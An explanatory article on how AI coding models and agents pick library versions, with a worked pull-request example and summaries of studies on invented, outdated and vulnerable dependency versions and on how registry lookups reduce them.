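# Reviewing AI-written code without fully understanding it, and the library versions that models invent

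## How a library version gets into a program, and who checks it

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for editing files, running commands and testing code. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent writes the program, and the developer or a colleague approves it. The agent also chooses which libraries of existing code the program will depend on, and which version of each. Models make mistakes here, such as naming software that does not exist, giving version numbers that nobody released, or calling a library in a way that its installed version does not support. The reviewer often cannot spot these mistakes because the faulty lines look much like correct code.

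Most professional developers now seem to use such agents, though estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 31% of developers in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, both from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The later figure, published in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), is based on about 1,100 respondents and covers agents for any kind of work; 37% used them daily. Newer polls give higher figures. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 people and gives figures for May to July 2026, reports that 90% of professional developers use coding agents at work weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells coding agents, although it reweighted its sample for familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*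 (2026), published in October, has the newest figure, which is that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. That percentage excludes people who don't use AI. Our World in Data adds that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample and that the survey's question about AI use changed in 2026.

Counts of projects give much lower figures than the polls. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 code repositories had adopted agents by February 2026. That estimate is older than the polls and can only include agents that leave a trace in a project's history.

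### Libraries, packages and version numbers

A library is code that other people wrote for reuse. For example, a Python programmer can fetch a web page by writing `import requests` and then `requests.get(address)`, and the Requests library handles the networking. A library's API (application programming interface) consists of the functions it offers, the parameters they take and the way they behave. If a function keeps its name but starts to return something different, programs that call it can go wrong even though their own code hasn't changed.

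A package is the published, installable form of a library. Package managers, such as pip for Python, download packages from a public catalogue called a registry. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyPI hosts over 600,000 packages. Registries distribute packages without guaranteeing them. For example, PyPI's page for the *Requests* package carries a notice that PyPI does not audit packages and cannot guarantee their quality or security.

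A package's name can differ from the name used to import it in code. Programmers install the image-processing library OpenCV as `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. According to OpenCV (2026), the names differ because the developers settled on `cv2` long ago and tutorials everywhere use it, while `opencv-python` is easier to find in a search. So a reviewer can conclude very little from an import that matches nothing in the list of packages.

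Version numbers usually have three parts. Under semantic versioning, library authors raise the first part (from 2.9.1 to 3.0.0) for changes that may break calling code, the second for new features, and the third for repairs only. They follow this convention loosely. Requests 2.34.2 is numbered as a repair, but some users may have to adjust the type annotations in their code, according to the release notes in Requests' *Community Updates*. The MySQL connector for Java went from the 9 series to 26.7.0 because its numbering scheme changed, so the size of the jump doesn't indicate how much broke.

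A project lists the packages it uses in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. An entry can be a pin, which specifies one exact version (`requests==2.31.0`), or a range, which allows any version within stated limits (`pandas>=2`, or `pandas>=2,<3`). A pin keeps the program on code that its developers have tried, but it also blocks every later security fix until somebody edits the line. A range lets in fixes, along with any breaking change within its limits.

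Packages depend on other packages, and the full tree for a typical application contains dozens or hundreds of them, most of which no one on the project chose directly. Both pandas, a library for tables of data, and `opencv-python` need the numerical library NumPy, and a Python program can load only one copy of it, so the version must suit both. The package manager's resolver searches for a set of versions that meets every package's requirements. Many projects save the result in a lockfile, a generated file that lists the exact version of every package in the tree, often with a checksum, a short code computed from the package's contents that reveals any later change. Without a lockfile, the same manifest can install different versions on different days.

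### From a line in the manifest to a running program

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a paper on a tool that checks agents' package choices against the registry, describes two ways an agent can add a library version to the manifest. The agent can edit the file directly and type a version number, or it can run a package-manager command. For example, `npm install react` fetches and records the latest release, while `npm install react@19.3.1` installs 19.3.1 even if a newer release is out. If the model types a version number without looking it up, the number can only come from its training data, which ends at the model's knowledge cutoff.

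Wang and colleagues contrast this with a developer who consults changelogs and security advisories before committing to a release. Most human developers are probably less careful than that. The wide use of Dependabot and Renovate, bots that propose updates to old pins, suggests that people often let their manifests go out of date. But a developer who types a version knows that she has picked one, while someone who accepts a generated file may not realise that there was a choice.

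The resolver then looks for a release that satisfies each entry. If there is none, installation stops with an error. If the entry names a real release, the package manager normally installs it, however old it is. Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrote correct code but pinned version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a Python encryption library. That release installs without an alert even though it has seven known vulnerabilities (publicly listed security flaws, usually numbered in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, catalogue).

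All this commonly happens on the developer's own machine, before any review. The agent installs the packages and runs the program to test it, so the libraries' code has already run by the time a colleague opens the proposed change. Wu and colleagues distinguish reviewing code from approving actions, because an agent may ask permission to install something or run a command, and the effects may never appear in the resulting code.

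The developer then submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the project. This typically starts continuous integration (CI), in which a fresh machine installs the packages from the manifest or lockfile, builds the program and runs the project's tests. A pass means that the versions exist and install together, and that whatever the tests exercise gave the expected results. Ordinary tests do not check for known vulnerabilities, though some projects add a scanner that does. Sharma and colleagues point out that update bots, which run on a schedule, detect an old version only after it has reached the repository.

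The reviewer sees the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. A line such as `requests==2.31.0` doesn't show when that version came out, which version is the latest, or what flaws are on record for it. For a range, the release that the resolver picked appears only in the lockfile, if the project has one, and changes to a lockfile can run to thousands of lines that code-hosting sites often collapse. The diff doesn't include the library's own code. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of some 14,300 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, the most common answer to a question about trust. A version number is about as easy to verify as anything in a pull request, since looking it up on the registry's page takes seconds, but the reviewer has to think of checking it and leave the diff to do so.

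After approval, the change is merged into the main code and ships. Servers or customers' machines may install the packages again, and if the manifest contains a range and there is no lockfile, they may get a release that CI never ran.

### One pull request with four errors

The pull request below contains one example of each error discussed in the later sections. The script sets negative stock figures in a shop's product table to zero, then downloads the product photos and shrinks them. A plus sign marks an added line. The name in angle brackets is a placeholder, because printing a plausible name could lead someone to register it.

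```
  requirements.txt
+ pandas>=2
+ requests==2.31.0
+ opencv-python==4.8.0
+ <invented-package>==1.2.0

  photos.py
+ import cv2
+ import pandas as pd
+ import requests
+ from <invented_package> import sharpen
+
+ products = pd.read_csv("products.csv")
+ products["stock"][products["stock"] < 0] = 0
+ products.to_csv("products.csv", index=False)
+
+ for product in products.itertuples():
+     reply = requests.get(product.photo_url)
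+     with open("photo.jpg", "wb") as file:
+         file.write(reply.content)
+     small = cv2.resize(cv2.imread("photo.jpg"), (200, 200))
+     cv2.imwrite(f"{product.id}.jpg", sharpen(small))
```

**An invented package** is a package name that a model gives when the registry has no package by that name. Sharma and colleagues give the example of `numpyfast`, which sounds like a real package. You can catch the error by searching PyPI, but only while the name is unregistered. Anyone can register it the next day, and the same line will then install whatever that person uploaded.

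**An invented version** is a version number that a model gives for a real package but that was never released. Here the package is `opencv-python` and the number is 4.8.0. The mistake is easy to make because OpenCV itself uses three-part numbers, while its Python package adds a fourth part to count packaging revisions. HumanSignal's *opencv-python-4.8.0.74 metadata and description*, a page on a mirror of PyPI, shows one real release in that series, and Ecosyste.ms' *opencv-python : 4.8.0.76* shows another. The pin `==4.8.0` matches neither, because pip treats a missing fourth part as zero. A reviewer who knows OpenCV well might approve the line because it follows OpenCV's own numbering.

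**An outdated or vulnerable version** is a real release that is no longer the latest, has known vulnerabilities, or both. Requests 2.31.0 is both. It dates from 22 May 2023, and the latest release is 2.34.2, of 14 May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of requests* shows that 2.31.0 was a security release that fixed a flaw in versions 2.3.0 to 2.30.0, so careful users once upgraded to it. Sharma and colleagues would call the pin `requests==2.31.0` stale but not the range `requests>=2.31.0`, because the range lets the resolver install the newest release. In their experiments, agents sometimes chose an old version on purpose, for compatibility.

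The best documented flaw in 2.31.0 is CVE-2024-35195. Requests normally checks a website's certificate, the proof that the site is what it claims to be, and a programmer can switch the check off with `verify=False`. If the first request to a host in a session uses `verify=False`, later requests over the same connection also skip the check, whatever their own setting. The advice on GitHub is to upgrade to 2.32.0 or later, but PyPI's *Requests* page marks 2.32.0 as yanked, meaning that its maintainers withdrew it and resolvers skip it unless a pin names it exactly. Ubuntu added the fix to its own copy of 2.31.0 but removed it a day later because it broke other packages, according to the changelog on Launchpad.

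VersionEye's *Python/requests/2.34.2*, a third-party table, lists three known vulnerabilities for Requests 2.31.0, two for 2.32.0, one for 2.32.4 and none from 2.33.0 on. Anyone can look up a pinned version in OSV, a public database that matches package versions to published flaws. A match does not prove that a particular program is at risk. For example, CVE-2024-35195 does not affect the script above, because the script never turns off certificate checks. However, the pin also sets the version for every other file in the project that uses Requests.

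**A version mismatch** occurs when code calls a library in a way that the installed version does not support or handles differently. The entry `pandas>=2` is harmless by itself, and Sharma and colleagues' tool would accept it because it admits the latest release, 3.0.6 in October 2026. The line that sets negative stock to zero works under pandas 2. But the resolver installs pandas 3, where that form of assignment leaves the table unchanged, so the script writes the negative numbers back to the file. PyPI and OSV don't reveal the problem, because the release is genuine and the fault is unrelated to security. A reviewer can find it in the pandas documentation, which describes the change for version 3.

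If the agent tries to install this manifest, pip stops at the OpenCV pin or the placeholder. The agent will usually get both errors on the developer's machine and rewrite those lines before anyone else sees them. The Requests pin and the pandas range both install. Unless the project scans for vulnerabilities or has a test with a negative stock figure, CI passes and the reviewer sees a pull request in which every package and version exists.

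## Version numbers written from memory

A language model that can't query the package registry writes a version number the way it writes any other text, by continuing a pattern. After `requests==`, it produces whatever usually came next in the manifests, tutorials and forum answers in its training data. For a popular library, that is normally a real release, because the same one or two numbers often follow the name. For a less common library, the model has often learned what the version numbers look like but not which ones exist.

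Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why training leaves such gaps. They compare writing text with the easier task of sorting an equal mix of valid and false statements. Any language model can do the sorting if you treat the statements it gives a high probability as valid. They prove that a model's rate of writing falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus two corrections. The first is small when there are many more possible falsehoods than valid statements, and the second when the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Spelling follows patterns, so models sort it well and rarely misspell words. Because birthdays follow no pattern, if 20% of those in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

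Version numbers follow patterns, as spelling does, but some parts are as arbitrary as birthdays. A library with a release 2.31.0 probably also had a 2.30.0, but nothing about OpenCV 4.8.0 implies that its Python package versions end in .74 and .76.

The proof covers a model that has had only its initial training on text. Later training turns the model into an assistant and could teach it to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores one that declines to answer when unsure. A model can often avoid guessing a library's version by leaving it out, since a manifest accepts a package name without a number, but it can't do this if the prompt demands a number.

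The numbers also tend to be old. When a model finished training in 2025, a release from 2023 had been appearing in manifests and tutorials for two years, while one from the previous month had hardly been mentioned. *Dated Data* (2024) documents a similar lag in other material, with a model's knowledge of a source often stopping well before the model's stated cutoff. This is partly because new snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contain a lot of older text, and partly because the filters that remove duplicates miss older copies that differ slightly.

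Newer training data may not be enough to fix this. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. For one group of places that the reform merged into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. Many models had learned about the reform and gave the new answer if the question mentioned it. The other four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave fewer old answers when the prompt stated a date after the reform. If the same happens with libraries, a model might have learned that pandas 3 exists and still write code and version numbers for pandas 2.

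Finally, a model can continue a sequence of version numbers past the end of its training data. If that data includes releases 2.2.0 to 2.2.3 of a library, 2.2.4 is a natural guess, and that release may exist by the time somebody runs the code.

### PinTrace: 1,000 questions and ten models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python tasks that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. They drew the tasks from Stack Overflow questions posted between 2020 and 2025 whose accepted answers import at least one third-party library. They sampled the questions so that the most popular libraries would not dominate. The tasks cover 267 libraries, although pandas appears in 142 tasks. Three quarters of the questions date from 2020 to 2022.

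Ten models answered each question once per format: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and seven models with downloadable weights. In one format, the prompt asked the model to put a version in a comment after each import, as in `import requests  # version==2.31.0`. In the other, it asked for the code plus a `requirements.txt` manifest with a version for each library. The answers then went through five stages:

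1. The model writes its answer in one of the two formats.
2. A script extracts every library and version. If the model gave no version, the script fills in the latest release as of February 2026.
3. The script asks PyPI whether each version exists. It also rejects releases that their maintainers have withdrawn and packages that PyPI doesn't list.
4. It looks up the remaining versions in an index of known vulnerabilities built from the OSV database.
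5. It installs all of a task's libraries together under Python 3.12 and runs a type checker, which compares the code's calls with the installed libraries' APIs without running the program.

Stack Overflow questions don't come with tests, so the researchers repeated the process on 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with test suites, and ran the tests to find out whether the programs worked.

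The table below shows the lowest and highest results among the ten models. A "library use" is one mention of a library in one answer.

| Measure | Versions in comments | Versions in a manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Library uses for which the model wrote a version | 26.8–95.2% | 6.5–59.2% |
| Written versions that exist on PyPI | 79.4–91.3% | 91.7–100% |
| Existing versions, written or filled in, with a known vulnerability | 32.9–45.8% | 16.3–32.4% |
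| Tasks with at least one vulnerable version | 36.7–55.7% | 21.8–44.3% |
| Tasks that install and pass the type checker | 19.7–63.2% | 45.3–66.7% |
| BigCodeBench tasks that pass their tests | 6.5–48.6% | 30.4–51.4% |

The format affected how often models wrote version numbers more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 wrote a version for 95% of library uses in comments but only 6% in manifests. The three closed models were all below 16% in manifests, where they mostly listed bare package names, which leaves the choice of version to the package manager. One small model, Qwen3-30B, wrote versions more often in manifests (59%) than in comments (27%).

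The study's worst results come from version numbers in comments, which pip ignores. A wrong number there does no harm until a person or an agent copies it into a manifest. The researchers installed the numbers as though that had happened, so the comment format is best understood as a test of what the models remember when they have to give an answer.

### Invented and outdated numbers

In the comment format, 2,998 of 26,691 library uses (11.2%) failed the check against PyPI. In 2,757 of these, the version fits the library's numbering scheme but matches no release. In the other 241, the model wrote an import name that differs from the package name, such as `bio` for `biopython`. The researchers may have caused some of these 241 failures, because they used an incomplete table to translate import names into package names.

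The 11.2% figure understates how often the models invented versions, because it is a share of all library uses, including those for which they wrote no version. Based on the rates for each model, the ten models wrote about 19,990 versions in comments, so roughly one in seven was invented. A few of the versions counted as invented may be real releases that the maintainers later withdrew, since the script rejects these too.

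The study's text and table also disagree about individual models. The text gives Qwen3-30B the lowest rate of invalid versions, 7.3%, while the table implies 20.6%, the highest. The text appears to divide the number of invalid versions by all library uses, and the table by only the versions the model wrote. This makes a big difference for Qwen3-30B because it wrote so few versions. By the table's measure, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.7%.

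The invented version in the pull request above, `opencv-python==4.8.0`, comes from this study. MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each produced it 16 times, and Qwen3.5 produced it 14 times. OpenCV's own "4.8.0" probably appeared far more often in their training data than the full package number.

When the models wrote real versions, they kept writing the same ones. Of the versions they gave for Requests, 75% were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3, and for Django REST framework, a library for building web services, 73% were 3.14.0.

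Wang and colleagues report that the median release date of these favourite versions was 9 to 31 months before each model's knowledge cutoff. More strikingly, models with very different cutoffs mostly wrote versions from around 2023. Kimi K2.5, with the shortest lag, had a median release date of July 2023, and Qwen3.5, with the longest, had one of June 2023. Their lags differ because their cutoffs do (April 2024 and January 2026). Those cutoffs may be wrong, because the developers don't publish them and the researchers had to ask the models, which are often wrong about their own cutoffs. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff of August 2025 is published, had a lag of about 16 months.

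Eight of the ten models also wrote some versions from after their cutoff, though these made up at most 3.75% of any model's total. The most widespread was NumPy 2.2.5, which was released in April 2025 and written by six models. The researchers conclude that the models extrapolated. That is plausible for some of the numbers, but Kimi K2.5, which wrote the most post-cutoff versions, reported a cutoff of April 2024 and came out in January 2026. Its training data may have included those releases. It would also be a coincidence if six models had extrapolated to the same NumPy release.

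### How many of the versions were vulnerable

In the comment format, the models chose at least one version with a known vulnerability in 37% to 56% of tasks. They tend to choose the same releases, so a developer who switches to another model is likely to get many of the same vulnerabilities. Ten releases account for 26% of all the vulnerable choices, and at least nine of the ten models produced Requests 2.31.0.

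However, these percentages don't apply to Python packages in general. The researchers sampled only libraries with at least one known vulnerability, because the others had no known vulnerable versions to find.

The counts must also include versions that the models didn't write. The most frequent vulnerable release in the study is Django 6.0.1, which appears 400 times across all ten models. But Django 6.0 only came out in December 2025, after the stated cutoff of nine of them, and GPT-5.4 wrote no versions from after its cutoff. The number must come mostly from the script, which filled in the latest release wherever a model had given none. The manifest results also suggest this, since the study counts 427 vulnerable versions for GPT-5.4, which wrote only about 176 versions in manifests.

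So a vulnerable version in this study didn't always come from a model's memory. This has little effect on the result for GPT-5.4's comments, because the model wrote nearly all of those versions itself. Of the versions in its comments that exist, 41% were vulnerable. In its manifests, where the script filled in the latest release for 94% of library uses, the figure was 22%. As a rough comparison on the same questions, relying on GPT-5.4's memory nearly doubled the share of vulnerable libraries, but taking the latest release didn't eliminate them.

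Wang and colleagues also found that between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a critical or high severity rating. Among all PyPI vulnerabilities in OSV, the share is 29%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the first figure counts versions and the second counts individual flaws, so a version with several minor flaws and one severe flaw would count as severe.

Between 72% and 91% of the flaws were public before the model's stated cutoff. The researchers conclude that the models could in principle have avoided them, but don't connect a version number with its security advisory when writing code. Upgrading afterwards is often hard. For 95% of the vulnerable releases, no version in the same major series was free of known vulnerabilities in February 2026, so a developer would have to move to a new major version and perhaps change the code. Requests is now an exception because its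 2.33.0 release has no known vulnerabilities.

### Whether the programs ran

Old and invented versions also stopped programs from running. In the comment format, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20% of the BigCodeBench tasks. For each model, 424 to 611 of the 724 tasks ended in an error before any test started, usually during installation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7% of the tasks in the comment format and 49% in the manifest format, where it mostly left versions out. Only GPT-5.4 did about equally well in both formats, at 48 to 49%.

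Some installations failed because a version didn't exist. Others failed because the versions conflicted, for example when two libraries needed different releases of a third. Still others failed because they depended on `distutils`, a module that Python dropped in version 3.12. The versions that models write from memory suit the Python of a few years ago, so the results depend heavily on which Python is used. With DeepSeek V3.2's versions, 91% of the BigCodeBench tasks installed and passed the type checker under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12 and 14% under 3.14.

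When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 had to add versions in comments, they wrote invalid Python in 126 and 337 of the 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks, respectively. These errors lower their compatibility scores but are unrelated to which versions they chose.

To find out how far off the versions were, the researchers took tasks that had failed to install and whose versions had no known vulnerabilities. They left the code unchanged and replaced the failing versions with ones up to three releases earlier or later, trying at most 40 combinations per task. This fixed the installation in 17% of cases for GPT-5.4 and up to 55% for Qwen3-30B. Between 8% and 46% of the tasks then also passed the type checker.

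The researchers take this as proof that the version caused the failures, not the code. This was already likely, because the installer never reads the program. The more useful result is that the models often missed a working version by only a few releases. The rates are minimums, since a wider search might have fixed more failures.

### A safety instruction and a list of safe versions

Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In another condition, they gave the model a version for each library in the task. This was the newest release without known flaws or, for the 9% of libraries that had no such release, usually the one with the fewest known flaws. The table shows five of the ten models, all in the comment format.

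| Model | Vulnerable tasks: no help | Told to be careful | Given versions | Tests passed: no help | Told to be careful | Given versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 42.4% |
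| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 7.9% | 32.4% |

The instruction made almost no difference to security. No model improved by more than 2.2 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got worse. The instruction did help several models write programs that ran, but the researchers don't explain why.

The supplied versions had a much larger effect. The share of vulnerable tasks fell to between 11% and 28%, and nine of the ten models passed many more tests. GPT-5.4 didn't, but the versions it chose had already installed well. The remaining vulnerabilities came partly from libraries with no clean release and partly from libraries the models added that weren't on the list. Adding descriptions of each library's functions to the prompt helped little further and sometimes made results slightly worse.

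So the models could use correct version information when they had it. They lacked the information itself, which a registry and a vulnerability database both provide for free. The study covers single answers, not agents that work in a loop with tools.

### Upgrade advice: inventing a version or staying put

PinTrace lets the model pick any version. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java, tested a harder task, in which the model is given a package and the version a company uses now and has to recommend which version to move to. Sonatype sells Guide, a product that gives AI agents this information, so it has an interest in showing that models do badly without it. Its counts of invented versions are still fairly easy to trust, because checking whether a version is in the registry takes no judgment.

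Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* covers 36,870 recommendations by GPT-5 for packages in four registries: Maven Central, npm, PyPI and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET. The packages came from real business applications. In 27.76% of the recommendations, the version didn't exist. Each recommendation also included GPT-5's level of confidence in it.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Invented versions | Share invented |
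|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.7% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.2% |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.4% |
| All | 36,870 | 10,235 | 27.8% |

In Sonatype's table, GPT-5 rarely expressed high confidence, and when it did, the version almost always existed. For invented versions, this contradicts Sonatype's statement that the model makes dangerous mistakes with high confidence. The model's stated confidence is therefore useful, but not enough to rely on. Discarding all the low-confidence answers would remove a third of the advice, and 18% of the remaining answers would still name invented versions.

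GPT-5's rate is about three times that of GPT-5.4 in PinTrace. This may be partly because GPT-5.4 is newer, but the tasks also differ. A model that can choose any version can name a well-known release such as Requests 2.31.0. A model that has to suggest an upgrade must usually name something newer than the version already in use, and Sonatype's applications date from the summer of 2025. The model is therefore more likely to need releases that appear rarely or never in its training data.

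A version that exists can still be a bad choice. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure. It also recommended `color` 5.0.1 and `color-string` 2.1.1, two npm releases that contained code for stealing cryptocurrency. According to Sonatype, the attack happened after the model's training data ended. If so, its training data can't have included these releases. It seems to have generated the version numbers by continuing each sequence.

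GPT-5's recommendations still raised the applications' average security score by 120% on Sonatype's scale. Always taking the latest version raised it by 267%, but Sonatype argues that this is too expensive because adapting the code would take, by its estimate, 314 hours per application.

Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 37,000 packages. Williams (2026) covered it on 25 March in *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades*. The older models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5, invented about one in four versions. The newer models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best of them invented about one in 16.

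Over the same period, the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to about 33%. Sonatype's figures don't establish its conclusion that the newest models "didn't learn which versions actually exist" and just became more cautious. If every extra "no change" replaced an answer that would have been invented, caution would explain about 16 of the 19 percentage points by which invention fell. But among the answers that did propose a new version, the invented share fell from roughly 30% to 9%, and this would be a real gain in knowledge if the extra "no change" answers replaced good and bad advice equally. The truth probably lies between these, but Sonatype doesn't report what older models had said about the packages for which newer ones advised no change.

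The prompt also limited how a model could signal a gap in its knowledge. It required a target version in a fixed format, so the natural way to avoid a guess was to repeat the current version. That answer could mean either that the package had no newer release or that the model lacked information about one. When asked for reasons, the models described some packages as finished and stable, and others as too obscure, too recent or too fast-changing for a reliable answer.

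Sonatype reports that 93% to 95% of the "no change" answers concerned versions without known vulnerabilities. But the most cautious models still left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity flaws in place by recommending no change. For example, four models advised staying on versions 15.3 to 15.5 of Next.js, a popular website framework. Those versions had a flaw that let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The flaw became public in December 2025, probably too late to be in the training data of any of the four models.

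Recommending a real version was sometimes worse than inventing one. Three models advised upgrading vLLM, a program for running language models, from 0.4.0 to 0.6.3, which would raise its critical and high-severity flaws from five to 16.

Sonatype gives conflicting accounts of whether the newer models leave companies safer overall. Following all of Claude Sonnet 3.7's advice left about 5,300 critical and high-severity flaws, while following all of Claude Opus 4.6's left about 4,100, a drop of 23%. But Sonatype says the newer models did worse on the average security score per application than GPT-5 had in the earlier study, which it attributes to the newer models' caution.

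Sonatype also tested its remedy by giving GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, access to Guide for 397 difficult packages. The share of invented versions fell from 88.9% to 6.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 without any lookup invented 32.0%. The drop looks larger than it would on ordinary packages, because Sonatype chose more than half of the sample from cases in which GPT-5 Nano had already invented a version. Sonatype also didn't test a model that could query the public registry, which would be enough to reject a version that doesn't exist. The experiment shows that a weak model with a lookup can invent fewer versions than a strong model without one, but it doesn't show that the lookup has to be a commercial product.

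### Models released since

The newest model in either study is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurements on later models. The closest evidence is about similar errors. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, reran the experiments behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classify 44% of the findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remains, and another 34% as weakened.

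In 2023, 55% of the citations in literature reviews by ChatGPT were fake, but recent models rarely invent citations. Models still invent package names, though less often than before, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) contains examples from Claude Haiku 4.5. Citations and package names are arbitrary details much like version numbers, so current models probably invent fewer versions than the models in PinTrace did, though how many fewer is unknown.

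A more recent article, *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026), reported in November that only 20% of AI-recommended dependencies were both real and free of known vulnerabilities. The figure comes from a CleanStart report that draws partly on published research. Endor Labs, a security company, had reported the same figure a year earlier, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks*. The newer figure is weak evidence because it may repeat the earlier result rather than come from a new test.

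Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave three coding agents 50 tasks in four programming languages and compared the packages they declared with those the programs needed. The agents often left out needed packages or listed unused ones, and newer agents were not meaningfully better. Malik mainly blames habits from the training data. The study examined which packages the agents listed, so it provides little evidence about invented version numbers.

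A model can name the right release and still write the wrong version range. *SemVerBench* (2026) contains 240 questions about the range rules in npm, Python and Cargo (Rust's package manager). Six leading models handled the simple forms perfectly but made systematic mistakes on harder ones, especially comparisons with an incomplete version number. These comparisons are easy to get wrong because the rules differ between systems. For example, `>1.2` excludes version 1.2.5 in npm but allows it in Python.

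The preference for old releases has not disappeared. In tests that Sharma and colleagues ran in autumn 2026, agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly avoided outdated versions when they queried the registry or let a package manager choose. But GitHub Actions, a CI system, has no package-manager command to fill in version numbers. In every run that needed a version for it, agents built on both models wrote an old one from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1.

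## What coding agents look up and what they type from memory

A coding agent that can run commands doesn't need to remember version numbers. To add a library to a Rust project, it can run `cargo add` with the library's name, and Cargo looks up the latest release and writes it into the manifest. `go get` with the suffix `@latest` does the same in Go, and `uv add` does in Python. If the agent types the entry into the manifest instead, nothing checks whether the number is current.

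In a small trial from July 2026, Claude Code looked up some package versions and typed others from memory. CHAINS (2026), the research project at KTH in Stockholm that develops YUL, gave it 20 short requests to set up or change a project. In three npm cases, Claude Code ran `npm install` and got the latest release. In nine cases, it typed an exact version that was out of date, such as Requests 2.32.3 when the latest was 2.34.2.

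In the other eight cases, the agent typed a range. YUL ignored ranges at that stage, but a range can be out of date too. For React, the agent wrote `^18.3.1`, which allows later releases only within the 18 series, but React had reached 19.2.8. It also wrote `pandas>=2.2,<3`, which excludes pandas 3. CHAINS points out both problems but calls `numpy>=1.26,<2.0` harmless, although NumPy 2.2.5 had been out for over a year. Counting these three ranges, the agent wrote an outdated entry in 12 of the 20 cases.

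### Sixty tasks in six ecosystems

Sharma and colleagues followed this with a larger experiment, published in November 2026. They took the ten most downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems (an ecosystem is a registry together with its tools and manifest format). For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line request that the package would help with, and the researchers reviewed each request. None of the requests mentioned a dependency or a manifest. For NumPy, the request was for "a script that does heavy numerical array and matrix computations".

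Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times without YUL and three times with it, for 720 runs in total. The researchers set aside runs in which the agent didn't add the intended package, mostly because it wrote the feature without a package. They counted a remaining run as outdated if the agent's entry excluded the latest release as of 2 October 2026. The table shows the outdated runs without YUL.

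| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |
| All except GitHub Actions and Maven | 6 of 86 (7%) | 5 of 79 (6%) |

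GitHub Actions accounts for more than half of each agent's outdated runs. Without it, the rates fall from 29% and 39% to 10% and 22%. Excluding Maven as well removes most of the remaining difference between the agents. In the other four ecosystems, the agents mostly ran a package-manager command that filled in the version. The few outdated Cargo entries came from runs in which an agent typed the number instead of running `cargo add`.

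The zeros for npm are weak evidence, because the agents completed most of the npm tasks without adding the intended package. The three repetitions gave nearly identical results. Opus had 14 outdated runs in each, so its 146 runs provide little more information than the about 49 in a single repetition.

The zeros for PyPI depend partly on counting open-ended ranges such as `pandas>=2` as current. The agents typed such ranges in a few cases, and the resolver can still install an older release, for example if a lockfile already specifies one or the machine's Python is too old for the newest.

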